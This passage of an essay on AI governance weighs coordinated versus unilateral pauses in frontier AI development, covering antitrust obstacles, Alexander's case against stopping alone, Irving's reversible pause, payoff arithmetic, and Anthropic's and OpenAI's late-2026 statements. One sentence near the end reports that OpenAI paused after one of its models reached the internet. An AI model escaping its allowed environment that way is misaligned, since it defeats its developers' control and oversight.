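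The labs would also have to agree on what to pause. The LessWrong post *AI breakout time* lists several options. Each company could stay at its present level, or those behind could catch up with the leader and go no further. The agreement could instead ban models above some level of dangerous capability, or limit how many chips a company owns or how much computing power it uses in one training run. Companies that are behind will object to the first option because it preserves the leader's advantage, and the leader will object to the second because it removes that advantage. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, the labs would also take the greatest risks after the pause if they had all drawn level.

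Even labs that agreed on all this might be breaking the law. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint pause may look like such an agreement. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, names this as a particular obstacle to the scheme it proposes. Under that scheme, any developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its work, the other developers learn of the failure and pause related work, and nobody resumes until adequate precautions are in place.

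The paper describes four versions of this scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree to pause together, let one auditor test all their models, or obey a law that requires tests and pauses. The legal problem is clearest when developers agree among themselves. Separate public pledges look less like an agreement, but a court might still treat them as one if each takes effect only when the others do. A law requiring the pause would largely avoid the problem, but protesters would then need to persuade legislators as well as chief executives.

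### Alexander's case against stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026, people who agree that AI could cause a catastrophe began to argue about whether careful labs should stop without waiting for the rest. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, already supported a mutual pause. In March, the blog's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* mocked opponents who kept replying that China would race ahead, even though the proposal was for both countries to stop training new models. In *Open Thread 427*, Alexander accepted that there were good objections to a pause but complained that the debate rarely reached them.

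His later essay "Against SURA" attacks a different proposal, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). Alexander defines it as the view that careful companies should stop, their careful employees should resign, and careful countries should restrict AI, whether or not they expect others to continue.

The blogger Zvi sets out Scott Alexander's argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander distinguishes Plan A, a global pause, from Plan C, which covers everything people might try without one. He thinks Plan A is best and worth working for but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of surviving depends on Plan C. In his view, Plan C depends on careful people being at the leading labs when the most dangerous systems arrive. If they have all stopped or resigned by then, people who worry less will do the work. Alexander also thinks that SURA could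 make a global pause less likely.

A blockade delays a careful lab for a day and leaves its staff in place, but a campaign that got every careful person to leave would change who builds the technology. The displacement objection to such a campaign is therefore stronger than the one critics usually raise against a blockade.

*Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) describes Plan C in more detail. Under this plan, the careful labs widen their lead as much as they can. Just before AI becomes truly dangerous, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before a less careful rival catches up. Alexander puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a very good version of this plan would work more than 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, the critic of Anthropic's promises, told him it was "extremely wild" to expect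 labs to solve the problem with a lead of six to twelve months.

Even that lead would be long by recent standards. A single careful lab would typically be about seven weeks ahead, and a group of careful labs would be seven months ahead only if it included all the leading American companies. Plan C therefore also requires a conditional pause, though among fewer labs than Trazzi's demand would cover.

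Whether SURA is a mistake depends on how much it damages Plan C and how much more likely it makes Plan A. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe under a global pause, and that the pause has a 10% chance of happening if the careful labs keep racing. The last column shows how likely the pause would have to become for stopping alone to be as good as racing.

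| Chance of avoiding catastrophe under Plan C if careful labs keep racing | The same chance if they have stopped and others have not | Chance of a global pause needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 65% | 40% |
| 75% | 73% | 18% |
| 20% | 10% | 21% |

In the first row, the careful labs would have to make a global pause four times as likely by stopping. That is a large effect to expect, so Alexander's argument is strong here. In the second row, stopping damages Plan C much less, so a smaller political effect would be enough. In the third, Plan C will probably fail anyway. People who believe this have less to lose from stopping, which helps explain why the most pessimistic people in this debate are often the keenest on SURA.

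Zvi agrees that SURA would hurt Plan C if everyone followed it, but is not sure it would if only a few more people stopped. Zvi also rejects the idea that a lab is justified in building something that might kill everyone because someone else will otherwise build it. Glover's weapons scientist gave the same excuse.

Vitalik, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that Plan C is equivalent to openly racing for national advantage, because in both cases people who think they are the good ones try to build dangerous AI first. He thinks a good rule should still work when everyone follows it, and points out that people on both sides of a conflict usually believe they are right. But as with Anthropic's argument for carrying on, a plan that any lab can claim to follow may still be right for one of them.

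Alexander replied that his first choice is still a mutual pause and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He objects only to the idea that the better side should give up when bargaining fails. Pace (2026) quotes the reply at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. In it, Alexander says he would not ask Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or ask a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace instead compares the careful lab to a militia that plans to overthrow the government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterwards.

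The Ukraine comparison leaves out the danger that a careful lab could cause a catastrophe with the system it builds to prevent one, whereas Ukraine's army does not threaten to destroy Ukraine's allies by winning. In Pace's comparison, the government can arrest both armed groups, but no government has yet shown that it can stop every AI lab. That is why Alexander wants a fallback.

### Irving's case for a pause that can end

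The best reply to Alexander changes the proposal. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (3 November 2026), the AI researcher Irving says that Alexander attacks a weak version of the unilateral pause and admits this deep into Alexander's essay. In Irving's version, a frontier lab announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research too. It moves the staff who did this work to its products and to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. If other labs don't follow, it resumes training.

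Irving's pause addresses much of Alexander's worry, because the careful people keep their jobs, the company keeps earning money, and it can return to the race if the pause fails. The pause is close to a conditional pledge, since the lab won't stop for good unless its rivals do too, but here the lab stops first. That shows rivals it is willing to make a sacrifice, which a promise about the future does not.

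The loss from pausing alone depends on how long the lab waits. Suppose the payoffs in the game build up evenly over time. A lab that pauses alone for the first tenth of the period gets nothing during the pause, then gets payoffs at a rate of 3 if its rival has joined, or 2 if it has gone back to racing. If the chance that the rival joins is p, the lab's expected payoff is 0.9 × (2 + p). When p is above 22%, this is more than the 2 it would get by racing throughout. If it waits for a quarter of the period, p has to be above 67%. Waiting for a third of the period would gain it nothing even if the rival were certain to join. A short pause can therefore be a reasonable gamble for a lab that would be foolish to stop for long.

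Irving also questions the usual assumption that a conditional promise must be easier to get than a pause. A company that makes such a promise has to decide later whether its rivals' promises are good enough for it to act. The evidence will be ambiguous and will depend on guesses about what everyone else expects, and companies seldom act on such evidence. But a lab that pauses on its own can define the pause to suit its existing teams, without first agreeing on the definition with its rivals.

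This is a good objection to treating the pledge as a small commitment, though Irving's version has a related problem. A lab still has to judge whether its rivals have followed before it resumes, and their response may only partly count. It can at least judge their actions, while a lab that has only made a pledge may have to judge promises. Alexander's worry also returns if the labs are level, because even a short pause can then put one behind.

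### The statements of 30 November

An essay Amodei published on 30 November 2026 showed how much a leading company was willing to do alone. Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable.

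The delay looks like Irving's proposal in some respects. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and similar teams, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei admitted that it would make up for part of the delay. But Anthropic did not make the length of the delay depend on its rivals. It will extend the delay if its own security work is not far enough along by January. In February, the company had dropped its promise to pause alone. It was now delaying work alone, but did not promise to do so again.

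The effect on the frontier may be small. In November, Zvi noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on Epoch AI's index. If the two companies really are level, most of the six-week delay will not carry over to the frontier.

Outsiders also have no way to check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original date and will know when training starts. The blog found that Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month in a filing of 26 October, before the November essay and before its shares went on sale. Anthropic is less likely to have invented the delay, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. A pledge between labs would need much better evidence than one company's word about its own schedule.

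In OpenAI's essay, published a few hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how far AI could surpass human intelligence and letting companies raise these limits as safety methods improved. They also called for common standards so that caution would not be penalised. This is the same reasoning as in the conditional demand, but they did not say that OpenAI would pause if the others did. UA.News notes that they did not say what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

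They did propose measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and OpenAI has promised to publish its results regularly. A shared measure could help labs define the level at which they would stop. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that labs calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

No rival appears to have announced a matching delay by early December. Zvi, in *AI #197*, a survey of that week's news, described Anthropic's steps as unilateral. A few days is too short to show that nobody will follow, and Anthropic had not asked anyone to. OpenAI had paused in September because one of its own models had reached the internet, not because a rival had stopped.

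A less demanding measure offers a more encouraging example. Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and OpenAI has since agreed to admit embedded evaluators in at least some form. This suggests that one lab can get another to follow when following is easy. It is weaker evidence about a pause, which could make a lab fall behind its rivals. But evaluators inside several labs could help verify a pause if the labs ever agreed to one.

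Amodei would prefer a law that makes American companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to improve its successors, and that has a regulator set limits no company may pass without suitable safeguards. Anthropic would then not have to trust its American competitors. Unlike a pledge by every major lab, though, the law would not bind Chinese developers.

### Which companies need persuading?

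Neither objection applies to the conditional demand if the labs meet its condition, because no rival is left to do the work or move ahead. Until then, the pledge doesn't delay any work, so its value depends on how much it raises the chance of a joint pause.

The objections also still apply to a blockade that makes this demand. Protesters who chained Anthropic's door shut until it signed the pledge would still slow only one lab, whereas those who marched in March and July made the same demand without slowing any.

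Protesters have the most to gain by persuading labs that would otherwise refuse to join a pause. Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would favour a universal pause, and Anthropic expects it would join one it could verify. Firmer statements from these two companies might persuade others, but a pause still wouldn't start if any major lab refused. Chinese developers may be among the hardest to persuade, and their offices are far from the marches in San Francisco.

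A public pledge could still be useful before it takes effect. Labs would find it harder to tell legislators that they cannot accept a limit because their rivals will not, and the pledge would show which companies had refused. But a lab could also use the pledge to answer its critics while continuing to race. For this reason, Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's earlier conditional promise as "a pledge that never has to be kept".

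OpenAI has promised in its charter since 2018 to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI itself judges whether a rival meets that description, and it has gone on competing. To avoid the same outcome, a pause pledge would have to name the labs that must join, specify the work they would stop, and let someone other than the labs decide when the condition had been met.
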